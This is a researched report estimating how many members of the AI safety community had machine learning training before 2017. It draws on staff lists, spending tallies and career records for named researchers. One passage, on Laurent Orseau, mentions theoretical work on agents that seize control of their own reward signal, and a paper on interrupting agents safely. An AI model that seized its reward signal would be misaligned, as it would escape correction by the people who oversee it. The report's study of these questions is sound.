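# Machine learning expertise in the AI safety community before 2017

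## What counts as machine learning training and as the AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of people who publicly say they work on or argue for reducing catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its oldest organisation dates from 2000. For most of the period before 2017, the community drew its ideas from philosophy, logic and decision theory. The AI systems that later became powerful came from machine learning, a field in which few of the community's members had trained or worked.

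The number of machine learning experts in the AI safety community has long mattered to outsiders because critics used it to judge whether the community's concerns deserved a hearing. In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander published a list of prominent AI researchers who had expressed concern. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, he was answering people who claimed that real AI researchers did not take the matter seriously. No published headcount of the community appears to record what its members trained in, so any figure depends on what counts as training in machine learning and who belongs to the community. Those definitions determine whether to include a mathematician who proves theorems about ideal learning agents but may never have trained a neural network, or a professor with decades of machine learning papers who may have voiced concern once and gone back to work.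 Because the community was so small, a few such decisions can change the total substantially.

### Machine learning and the early theory

Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. In machine learning (ML), the programmer instead writes a procedure that finds the rules from data or from trial and error. *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* is a good plain account from the period. It contains the notes of two meetings that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, held with the three young researchers in spring 2015. Its first example is supervised learning, in which people label many pictures "cat" or "dog" and the computer works out a function from picture to label.

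Neural networks are one way of representing such a function. A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels becomes a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable weights $W$ and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, giving $f(Wh)$, where $f(x)$ might be $\max(0, x)$. The last layer's output serves as a set of probabilities, one for each possible label. To train the network, the researcher runs labelled pictures through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Deep learning uses this procedure to train networks with many layers.

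In reinforcement learning (RL), a system takes actions, receives rewards or penalties, and is trained to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. This is harder than labelling pictures because each action changes the situations that come after it. Putting petrol in a car, for example, pays off only when one later wants to drive somewhere. DeepMind, a London company, combined RL with a neural network in a program that played Atari games, where the network interpreted the screen and the RL part chose the moves.

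Choosing the number of layers, their shape and the order of the training data was "more of an art than a science", according to Open Philanthropy's notes. This is the best reason to treat hands-on experience as a separate qualification, since nobody could learn to make these choices from reading the theory.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, focused on mathematics rather than machine learning. In April 2013 it announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and turn to "Friendly AI math research", meaning mathematics that might help someone build an advanced AI with humane values (MIRI 2013). It asked its readers to refer mathematicians to it, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they share the concern behind it. MIRI had published little of this research before. According to its *2013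 in Review*, it published about as much that year as in all earlier years combined.

One of the problems came from Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, a consistent formal system that can do arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Suppose an AI will rewrite itself only when it can prove that the new version is trustworthy. If the new version reasons by the same rules, the AI cannot prove this, so it must either stay as it is or accept weaker successors. A four-person workshop in November 2012 had already produced a related result, a logic that assigns probabilities to statements and so gets around Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define its own truth.

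Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the programme in full and defended it by analogy with chess. Before anyone could write a practical chess program, someone had to describe the game as a tree of moves that a player searches. Nobody can search the whole tree, but we need the idea of it to understand why a shortcut works. They wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. They started from Ray Solomonoff's model, in which a predictor receives one bit at a time and predicts the next, giving every computable explanation of the data a weight that falls as the explanation gets longer. They then asked what changes when the predictor is part of the world it predicts, how an agent should make decisions, and what probability a reasoner should assign to a mathematical claim it has not yet proved.

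Machine learning research and MIRI's programme both use probability, which can make them look more alike than they are. ML researchers use it to fit models to data on real computers, and they test how well the models work. MIRI used it to describe what an ideal reasoner ought to believe, and its results were definitions and proofs. MIRI chose this approach deliberately. In its transcript of a strategy discussion from October 2013, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, guesses that the easiest route to general AI is "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and contrasts it with a system designed with safety in mind from the start.

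The line blurred in 2016, when MIRI assigned half of its team, three people, to problems posed in ML terms (MIRI 2016). One problem was how a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty ground only on sunny days could notice that its data do not determine how to classify a tank in sunshine. MIRI expected this work to be better suited to collaboration with ML researchers than its recent work on logic and game theory, which suggests how far that earlier work had been from ML. MIRI also renamed the older programme to keep the two distinct, as a later note to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains. The change of subject does not show whether the researchers had ML expertise, because a person can write about classifiers without having built one.

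### Dates

Timelines Wiki gives all the dates below except that of AlexNet.

- 2000: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI.
- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opens at Oxford University.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, wins the leading image recognition contest.
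- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom, head of FHI, publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the risk.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes an open letter in January and announces its first research grants in July.
- December 2015: OpenAI, a research laboratory with backing from Elon Musk and Sam Altman, announces itself.
- June 2016: Six researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda for existing ML systems.
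- August 2016: Stuart Russell launches the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

AlexNet came twelve years into this history, and deep learning researchers were rare everywhere before then. David Krueger, who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, recalls in *Diary of a doomer* that only a handful of research groups worked on the subject when he discovered it. This rarity could explain a lack of deep learning researchers in the AI safety community in 2010, but not a lack of ML researchers in general, because ML was already a large field.

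Krueger also says that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction, after Owain Evans. Nobody can check this, but if it is even roughly right, most people who had both machine learning training and that worry before 2013 had trained before they started worrying, or had trained for some other reason.

### Two senses of training, three grades of involvement

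A person counts as ML-trained in the strict sense on a given date if, by then, they had produced ML work and either held or were pursuing a research degree in machine learning or had a job doing ML research. The broad sense adds people with research training in a neighbouring field: RL theory, statistics, learning theory (the mathematics of how much data a learner needs), planning, or probabilistic programming. The date matters because several people who are now famous for ML had done none of it when they first took up AI safety.

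This report also needs a rule for who belonged to the community. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the researcher Katja Grace remembers about twenty people in the South Bay, south of San Francisco, who worried about AI in 2009, and many more who commented on the relevant blogs. Either group could be counted as the community of that year. Public statements are a better test of membership than social ties, and this report sorts the people who meet that test into three grades.

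Full-time safety work means that reducing risk from advanced AI is the person's main job. Part-time safety work means doing research or advising on the subject, such as through a paper, a grant project or a standing advisory role, alongside other duties. Stated concern means that the person has argued in public that the risk is real but has done no work on it.

| | ML-trained, strict sense | ML-trained, broad sense only |
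|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety work | Researcher at an ML laboratory whose job is safety | Learning theorist on the staff of MIRI or FHI |
| Part-time safety work | Doctoral student in deep learning who co-writes a safety paper | Theorist who proves results at MIRI's workshops |
| Stated concern only | ML professor who argues publicly that the risk is real | Statistician who does the same |

People with neither kind of training have no cell, however much they contributed. Bostrom is the obvious example.

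The bottom row of the table is the least reliable. FLI's January 2015 letter called for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, which someone might have signed only because they wanted dependable software. Krueger told his research group's mailing list at the time that the document of research priorities behind the letter lacked urgency, probably by design, to win wider support. A signature alone therefore does not qualify someone for the table. It is harder to avoid leaving out people who worried only in private, since we require public statements. Krueger's own message, for example, went only to colleagues.

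### Hard cases

Stuart Russell belongs in the strict group because he had published on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave. This is ML on any ordinary reading. He also co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which Krueger places in the era before deep learning, and some researchers in the newer school dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-written logical systems that came before ML. They were judging him by fashion and treating "machine learning" as if it meant "deep learning". A count of only the people who had built deep networks would exclude him and be smaller.

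Counting only people with doctorates would wrongly exclude Chris Olah, who has no university degree. According to Open Philanthropy, by the spring of 2015 he had spent two to two and a half years on ML, partly at Google, studying first how a network's settings affect its performance and then how to visualize what happens inside it. He counts as trained in ML in the strict sense because of his employment and the work he had done.

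Paul Christiano had plenty of formal training, but it was in theoretical computer science, and in 2013 he was developing the probabilistic logic from MIRI's workshop. The list of neighbouring fields does not include theoretical computer science as a whole, but learning theory is one of its branches, and Christiano's research touched on it closely enough to put him in the broad group. Co-writing "Concrete Problems" does not put him in the strict group, because the paper sets out an agenda for ML research and the strict group requires having carried some out.

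Marcus Hutter's students are the hardest group to classify. Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that no real computer could run, and Soares and Fallenstein took it as one of their starting points. His students knew the mathematics of RL, often better than the people who programmed it, but they could write a thesis on AIXI without training a system. They therefore belong in the broad group by default. A student who went on to run experiments or take a research job at an ML company counts in the strict group from that date. Legg, who had worked with Hutter on a formal measure of intelligence, belongs in the strict group from 2010 at the latest, when he co-founded DeepMind.

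### Dario Amodei, by date

Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the clearest example of why a count needs dates. Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD* lists a Princeton doctorate in physics and biophysics, with a thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits. He studied biological circuits, using electrical recordings. At Stanford's medical school he then used mass spectrometry to study the proteins of the cell and to look for signs of cancer. None of this is ML, and biophysics is not one of the neighbouring fields, though a generous reader might count him in the broad group because his work involved statistics.

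On 27 October 2013 he was one of three guests who met MIRI's leaders to question their strategy. MIRI listed him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, though in the transcript he asks sensible questions about neural networks and machine vision. Another guest, Jacob Steinhardt, was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford who worked on ML. Someone counting today would call both men ML researchers, but only Steinhardt was one at the time.

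When the two men met Open Philanthropy in March and April 2015, Amodei was a research scientist working on speech recognition at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. According to the notes, he explained why error rates were near 30 per cent in noisy surroundings and 6 to 7 per cent in quiet ones, and how one might split a network across a hundred graphics processors. So he joined the strict group sometime in the seventeen months between the two meetings.

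We can probably narrow the window further. NDTV's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei shifted from biology to AI* reports that Amodei went to Baidu to work with Andrew Ng, and *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) reports that Ng's appointment there became public only in May 2014. If Amodei followed Ng, the earliest plausible date is the middle of 2014. The date would be later if "work to show" must be a published paper.

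His grade of involvement changed separately. In 2013 he had at most stated a concern, and he told MIRI that one of its main examples of AI going wrong seemed implausible to him. By the summer of 2016 he was at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) named him and Olah as leaders of the "Concrete Problems" agenda. From then on he belongs in the strict column, in the row for part-time safety work.

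## Published headcounts and spending tallies

Published estimates of the AI safety community's size before 2017 put an upper bound on how many ML-trained people it could have employed, but they don't give the actual number because none of them includes data on training.

Two of the estimates date from early 2017 or soon after. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimates the field's annual spending since 2014 and the number of researchers at a few organisations at the end of 2016. *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017), a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates how many people worked on the problem worldwide.

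Other figures were compiled retrospectively. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists safety organisations with their founding dates and current staff, which also yields a figure for every earlier year. McAleese made a first version in 2022. AI Watch, a database developed by Issa Rice, lists people's positions at organisations connected with AI safety, many with starting dates.

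Several of these counts use full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one.

| Count | Date | Who or what qualifies | Unit | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | February 2017 | Projects explicitly aimed at existential risk from superintelligent machines | Dollars, and FTE for some employers | Budgets, grant records, conversations | $1.75m in 2014, $3.28m in 2015, $6.56m in 2016 |
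| Wiblin | 2017 | People working directly on the problem | People | 80,000 Hours' own estimate | Fewer than 100 |
| McAleese's first version | 2022 | Researchers working to reduce existential risk from AI | FTE | Staff pages, enquiries, publications, LinkedIn | 300 technical and 100 other, in 2022 |
| McAleese | 2025 | Safety staff at organisations that focus on it or contribute significantly | FTE | Staff pages, LinkedIn, publications | 600 technical and 500 other, in 2025; backdated, 56 technical in 2015 and 108 in 2016 |
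| AI Watch | June 2024 edition | Anyone with a position at a listed organisation | Positions started | Contributors' entries | 359 in 2015, 627 in 2016 |

### Spending and staff, 2014 to 2016

Farquhar included projects that people in the field pointed out to him or that described themselves as working to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. If an organisation spent only part of its effort on AI safety, he estimated that share. He left out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification (proving that a program does what its specification requires). Some of that work might have helped, but he found it hard to judge its relevance or obtain its budgets. His figures therefore exclude ML researchers who made systems more reliable for ordinary commercial reasons.

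| Spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical work in industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical work at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

In 2014 almost all of this work took place at MIRI and at FHI, which mostly studied strategy. Total spending then roughly doubled each year, but the number of researchers probably grew more slowly. Farquhar assumed that a researcher in industry cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. If someone on a small salary at a non-profit moved to OpenAI, his estimate of their cost rose about tenfold. Several important researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI, so part of the growth in industry came from people already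 in the community.

The jump at universities also results partly from an accounting choice. FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, but Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent of the money in 2016 and the rest later, because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. Some recipients may have started sooner.

Farquhar's staff figures are more useful than his spending figures for counting people. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably came next, with three to four full-time equivalents, most of whom had only just joined. He based the DeepMind figure on anecdotal information about hiring, and DeepMind had not confirmed it.

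He then wrote that "OpenAI and GoogleBrain probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs", which could be a combined figure or a figure for each company. The total for the three industry groups would be 3.5 to 5.5 FTE on the first reading and 4 to 7 on the second.

The two ends of his range probably refer to OpenAI and Google Brain. For 2016 he estimated budgets of $450,000 for OpenAI and $150,000 for Google Brain, which at $300,000 per researcher would pay for one and a half people and half a person. Together the two companies had two full-time equivalents, and industry as a whole had five or six. These figures were also guesses. For OpenAI he supposed, with a question mark, that one person worked on safety full time and another half time, and for Google Brain he relied on informal conversations.

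Even on the most generous reading, three of the world's leading ML laboratories together employed the equivalent of seven safety researchers. It is more likely that these laboratories and MIRI together had 12 or 13 technical safety researchers at the end of 2016.

### Fewer than 100, or at most 30

80,000 Hours, in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), put total research funding at "well under $10 million a year". The following year Wiblin gave more exact figures, $3 million for 2015 and $9 million for 2017, and estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe.

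Wiblin's figures are probably not an independent check on Farquhar's. His spending figures are close to Farquhar's $3.28 million for 2015 and to one of Farquhar's forecasts for 2017, $9.09 million, which left out rationality training. 80,000 Hours was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, for which Farquhar made his tally. Wiblin attached the same footnote to the headcount and to the $9 million, so both may rest on the same data.

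"Fewer than 100" covers strategy as well as technical research, and it is an upper bound, consistent with a true number of 95 or 25. Because the field was growing, the bound should also hold for 2015 and 2016.

Two people have offered lower numbers from memory or general knowledge. In a comment on McAleese's 2025 estimate, a reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that "at most 30 people" were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese's reply calls him only Daniel, a name several people in the field share, so it is hard to judge how much of the field he knew. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said in a 2022 Twitter thread that there had been about 30 technical researchers in 2017. Neither man published a list of names. Their guesses fit with Farquhar's 12 or 13 at four employers, because FHI had some technical staff, CHAI had just opened, and some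 university researchers had grants.

If Daniel is right, fewer than 30 ML-trained people did full-time safety work in 2015, and probably far fewer, since his total included MIRI's mathematicians and perhaps FHI's philosophers. His total is little help in estimating how many people did safety work part time, since he may or may not have thought of an ML student who wrote one safety paper.

### Working backwards from 2025

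McAleese found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the number of safety staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. To graph the field's growth since 2010, he assumed that each organisation had always had as many safety staff as it had in 2025. The graph therefore shows organisations opening and closing, but not changes in their size while they were open.

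DeepMind shows how badly this can go wrong. McAleese gave it 30 technical safety FTE in 2025 and a founding date of 2010. Holding the number constant puts 30 safety researchers there in 2016. In reply to Daniel, he agreed that his total for 2015 was too high and suggested starting each organisation with one FTE and adding staff at a steady rate. For DeepMind in 2016, six years into a period of fifteen, this gives

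$$1 + 29 \times \frac{6}{15} = 12.6.$$

| Assumption about DeepMind | Safety FTE in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 30 in every year since 2010 | 30 |
| Steady growth from 1 in 2010 to 30 in 2025 | About 13 |
| Steady growth from 0 in 2014 to 30 in 2025 | 5 or 6 |
| Farquhar's estimate for the end of 2016 | 3 to 4 |

The straight line still gives at least three times Farquhar's number, partly because it starts too early. DeepMind existed for years before it had a safety team. Farquhar recorded no safety spending in industry in 2014, and a line that starts from zero in that year comes much closer to his figure. Another reader told McAleese that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people in 2025. If so, McAleese's figure for the present was too low, but correcting it would move the 2016 estimate further from Farquhar's, since a line from 1 to 40 gives about 17 in that year.

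The same assumption inflates the count for the whole field. Five entries on McAleese's list existed in 2015: DeepMind with 30 FTE, MIRI and FHI with 10 each, the Czech company GoodAI with 5, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They add up to 56, and DeepMind accounts for more than half. Five more entries dated 2016 bring the total to 108. Two of these are university groups, one led by David Krueger with 15 FTE and one led by Jacob Steinhardt with 9. McAleese had marked both starting dates as rough guesses in 2022. Krueger almost certainly did not lead a group of 15 in 2016, since Wiblin described him as a doctoral student in 2017.

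These errors distort a count of ML researchers more than a count of the whole community. For MIRI, the backdated figure of 10 is close to the seven fellows Farquhar counted. For DeepMind and OpenAI together, McAleese's list implies 45 FTE in 2016, eight to ten times Farquhar's 4.5 to 5.5. The ML laboratories grew most after 2016, so projecting their later size backwards overcounts ML researchers in particular. An estimate based on the backdated figures would therefore greatly overstate the share of the early community that knew ML.

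Applying McAleese's suggested correction to every organisation on his list gives about 25 FTE in 2015 and 33 in 2016. The 2015 figure agrees with Daniel's "at most 30", but partly by luck, because it still includes about 11 safety researchers at DeepMind. Farquhar estimated DeepMind's safety budget that year at $400,000, enough for one or two researchers.

A reader noticed that McAleese's new data implied more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2022 version had implied fewer than 50. The reader suspected that McAleese kept finding people who had already been working on the problem for years, which would mean his current totals were also too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, and that the 2022 version had assumed steady growth. The changed assumption seems to explain most of the difference, because the longer list of organisations gives 33 researchers for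 2016 if growth is assumed to be steady.

Headcounts can depend as much on who counts as a researcher as on the date. In 2022 McAleese first estimated that CHAI had 30 researchers, and a reader replied that perhaps six people there, including Stuart Russell, were doing recognisable safety research. McAleese then counted 40 people on CHAI's website, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and settled on an estimate of 25. CHAI is one of the places where ML training was common, so a count of ML-trained people depends heavily on whether it includes students.

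### Positions in AI Watch

AI Watch lists 359 positions that began in 2015 and 627 that began in 2016. Subtracting all recorded departures from the positions known to have begun by the end of 2016 leaves about 1,700, at least seventeen times Wiblin's upper limit.

Much of the excess comes from listing an organisation's staff and associates whatever their role. The database lists 363 people under OpenAI, including engineers, managers and office staff as well as safety researchers. It also lists the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda under FLI, and the investor Peter Thiel under MIRI. Rice himself describes an entry, on his site, as mostly a sign that someone is associated with the community.

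Because each entry is a position, one person can appear many times, as Paul Christiano does with positions at ten organisations. Many people who left also still seem to hold their positions, because 6,172 of the 9,061 positions have no recorded end date.

The column for the subject of each position is blank for 8,928 positions, or more than 98 per cent, so it cannot be used to separate researchers from everyone else. Only 49 positions in the database are labelled "technical research", and that label would cover a logician at MIRI as well as an ML researcher. The rise from 359 to 627 is therefore weak evidence that ML researchers were joining the community. OpenAI's ordinary recruits account for some of the increase, since 2016 was its first full year of hiring.

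80,000 Hours later used these lists to estimate a headcount for its 2022 guide, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. It estimated what proportion of each organisation's listed staff worked directly on reducing existential risk. This required a good deal of subjective judgement, such as deciding whether a research agenda was about AI safety in particular. The 90 per cent confidence interval was about 100 to 1,500 people. A similar estimate for 2015 or 2016 would have to rely on older and patchier records.

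### Spending on machine learning

Farquhar came closest to recording how much of the field's work involved ML, because he listed a subject for each project in his budget. He labelled the work at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and CHAI "Technical Deep RL". Combined spending on these four was zero in 2014, $0.70 million in 2015 and $1.65 million in 2016, a quarter of that year's total. He labelled MIRI's main budget of $1.75 million "Logic".

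The labels are rough. CHAI's project was on inverse reinforcement learning, which need not use deep networks. Other ML projects were labelled only "Technical", including a Georgia Tech grant to predict when a deep network will be wrong. Five university grants with this label have titles that clearly concern machine learning. Counting them would add about $0.3 million in 2016 and bring ML work to just under $2 million, or 30 per cent of all spending.

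A project's subject also does not establish what its researchers had studied. DeepMind could hire a pure theorist, and someone on MIRI's "Logic" budget could have studied ML beforehand.

All of these tallies probably miss university ML researchers who worked on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. A university researcher named Ben made this criticism of McAleese in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and thought the tally missed more people than it wrongly included. For the years before 2017, the overcount at DeepMind and OpenAI is probably the larger error, but his point still applies to part-time work. A doctoral student in an ordinary ML group could write a safety paper without receiving a safety grant or appearing on a safety organisation's staff page.

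Farquhar's zero for ML in 2014 has to be read the same way. Jacob Steinhardt was already at Stanford, but Farquhar records no safety spending there until 2016.

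## A name-by-name count from staff lists and career records

Students and professors missing from the staff tallies have to be counted by name. A check of 25 people suggests that about 14 members of the AI safety community (range 7 to 19) had ML training in the strict sense at the end of 2016, and about 21 (range 14 to 25) had it in the broad sense. Only seven of those 21 worked on safety full time. Five years earlier, Shane Legg of DeepMind may have been the only member with ML training in either sense.

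The list begins with 24 people who wrote safety papers, held safety posts or received safety grants at the main ML laboratories and universities. It adds Steve Omohundro, who did ML research long before most of the others. Each person is included because of their own public statements or published work, so having a worried supervisor or employer is not enough.

Interviews, biographies and thesis records give dates for Legg, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau. For most of the others, AI Watch lists undated affiliations and no degrees. Some affiliations on the site are from after 2017. The five it lists for Amodei, for example, include Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. The degrees and dates for the people in this second group therefore come from general knowledge of the field, not from individual documents, and some could be off by a year.

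In the table, a person is "firm" if they clearly belonged to the community by the end of 2016, "probable" if the evidence is thin, such as a single joint paper, and "doubtful" if a reasonable person could leave them out. The low total includes only the firm names, the middle total adds the probable ones, and the high total includes everyone.

| Person | Workplace, end of 2016 | Research training | First documented concern or safety work | Grade | Sense | Inclusion |
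|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Doctorate on AIXI, 2008 | Interview, 2008 or 2009 | Part-time | Strict | Firm |
| Laurent Orseau | DeepMind | Doctorate, 2007; AIXI theory | Paper on interrupting agents, 2016 | Part-time | Strict | Firm |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, from about then | Doctorate on AIXI, 2016 | Paper with MIRI staff, 2016 | Full-time | Broad, probably strict | Firm |
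| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Doctorate in statistics, 2016 | Co-founding FLI, 2014 | Full-time | Broad, probably strict | Firm |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | No degree; ML research from 2012 or 2013 | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Part-time | Strict | Firm |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Software engineer | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Part-time | Strict | Doubtful |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Doctorate in biophysics; ML at Baidu | Discussion with MIRI, 2013 | Part-time | Strict | Firm |
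| John Schulman | OpenAI | Doctorate on RL, 2016 | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Part-time | Strict | Probable |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, part-time | Doctoral student in theoretical computer science | Logic research with MIRI, 2013 | Part-time | Broad, possibly strict | Firm |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Doctorate, 1986; inverse RL | Newspaper article, 2014 | Part-time | Strict | Firm |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley | Doctoral student in AI | Paper on cooperative inverse RL, 2016 | Full-time | Strict | Firm |
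| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Doctorate in robotics, 2015 | The same paper | Part-time | Strict | Probable |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley and OpenAI | Doctorate on robot learning, 2008 | The same paper | Part-time | Strict | Probable |
| Andrew Critch | MIRI | Doctorate in mathematics, on statistical models | MIRI's ML agenda, 2016 | Full-time | Broad | Firm |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Doctoral student in ML | Discussion with MIRI, 2013 | Part-time | Strict | Firm |
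| Percy Liang | Stanford | Doctorate in ML, 2011 | FLI grant, 2015 | Part-time | Strict | Doubtful |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Stanford | Doctorate, 2015; probabilistic programming | Papers on inferring preferences, by 2016 | Part-time | Broad | Probable |
| Owain Evans | FHI | Doctorate, 2015; probabilistic programming | The same papers | Full-time | Broad | Firm |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI | Master's in computer science | MIRI's ML agenda, 2016 | Full-time | Broad, possibly strict | Firm |
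| Patrick LaVictoire | MIRI | Doctorate in mathematics | MIRI's ML agenda, 2016 | Full-time | Possibly broad | Doubtful |
| David Krueger | Montreal | Graduate student in deep learning | Workshop paper with Leike and Evans, 2016 | Part-time | Strict | Probable |
| János Kramár | Montreal | Graduate student in deep learning | Volunteering for FLI, by 2015 | Concern only | Strict | Probable |
| Tom Everitt | Canberra | Doctoral student, AIXI theory | Papers on self-modifying agents, 2016 | Full-time | Broad | Firm |
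| Marcus Hutter | Canberra | Devised AIXI | The same papers | Part-time | Broad | Probable |
| Steve Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems | Doctorate in physics; ML research around 1990 | "The Basic AI Drives", 2008 | Part-time | Strict | Doubtful |

### Legg, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt

Legg, a New Zealander, studied mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). He later told TIME that in those years he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that human-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. This led him back to university. He began a doctorate with Hutter in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003 and defended his thesis on 17 June 2008. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's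 notice of the defence, lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks with memory, as co-adviser. The thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), has 190 pages on the best possible behaviour of an agent in an environment it does not know. Because this work is theoretical, it would on its own put Legg only in the broad group.

His tie to the Singularity Institute dates from the same year. When he finished, he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. He then took a research post at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, he says he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but is "not expecting much", because the problem is so tricky. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in 2008 or 2009, since Legg refers to his finished thesis and seems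 to mean about 2015 by "the middle of the next decade". He also says he is working on learning algorithms and neural networks, which brings him close to the strict sense even before DeepMind.

In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis, a fellow researcher at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to an account on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at Eliezer Yudkowsky's annual conference on AI and won his backing for the company. If this is right, the Singularity Institute's circle helped to launch DeepMind as well as rewarding Legg's thesis. In a 2011 interview on the blog LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century.

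Legg counts as concerned in 2011 and 2013 and as a part-time safety researcher only in 2016, because Farquhar's tally shows no industry spending on safety before 2015. TIME's profile, however, can be read to mean that he has led DeepMind's technical safety team since the company was founded.

Amodei took almost the opposite path, from experimental biology into ML. By spring 2015 he was doing hands-on engineering at Baidu. According to the notes of his meetings with Open Philanthropy, he would typically build a speech recogniser, try it on a demonstration server, guess what caused its errors, and change the system. He and Steinhardt were both scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. He moved to Google Brain and then, in 2016, to OpenAI, where he led the early safety work. If he was the one full-time safety researcher in Farquhar's guess about OpenAI, he belongs one grade higher in the table,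 though the totals stay the same.

By spring 2015 Olah had worked on ML for two to two and a half years, so he started between autumn 2012 and spring 2013. He began with small networks. In one blog post he used networks with so few neurons in each layer that he could draw how each layer bends the space in which the data lie. At Google he developed ways to look inside larger networks and applied them to models the company had already built, including one for translation. At the end of 2013 he was not studying for a research degree and, as far as is known, had no research job, so the count leaves him out for that year but includes him by 2015. Researchers now treat looking inside networks as a branch of AI safety, but the 2015 notes describe it only as a way to understand networks, so "Concrete Problems" is his first clear contribution to safety.

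Steinhardt is the simplest case because he was a doctoral student in Liang's group at Stanford from before the October 2013 meeting with MIRI until after 2016. He studied how a program should reason about probabilities when the full calculation would take too much computing power, and how much data a learner needs when its computing power is limited. He split his time roughly evenly between looking for flaws in existing methods, building better ones and testing them on concrete tasks. His first statement of concern is harder to date. In 2013 he questioned MIRI's strategy in a long recorded discussion, which suggests that he took the risk seriously but is weaker evidence than an essay arguing that the risk is real. The middle total for 2013 includes him, but the low total does not.

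### DeepMind

Orseau took his doctorate in 2007 and became an associate professor at AgroParisTech, a French institute for the life sciences, the same year. MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) is an interview about his theoretical work with Mark Ring, which included agents that seize control of their own reward signal. In it, he says that future AI systems will probably face a huge number of attempts to modify them, and that designers should not assume the systems' code and memory are safe. He does not argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, so he counts toward the middle total only from 2016, when he was at DeepMind and co-wrote a paper on how to interrupt an agent safely.

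The interview also shows how far this theory was from deep learning. A year after AlexNet, when Orseau listed methods that might lead to thinking machines, he introduced deep networks with the words "let's get bold".

Leike moved from theory to experiments. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says he became interested in AI safety around 2012, while working on software verification during a master's degree. He then wrote a doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter. He chose theory because nobody yet knew what a general AI would look like, but he changed his mind when DeepMind's Atari program and AlphaGo showed that deep RL worked. By then, he says, his own tools were "very theoretical".

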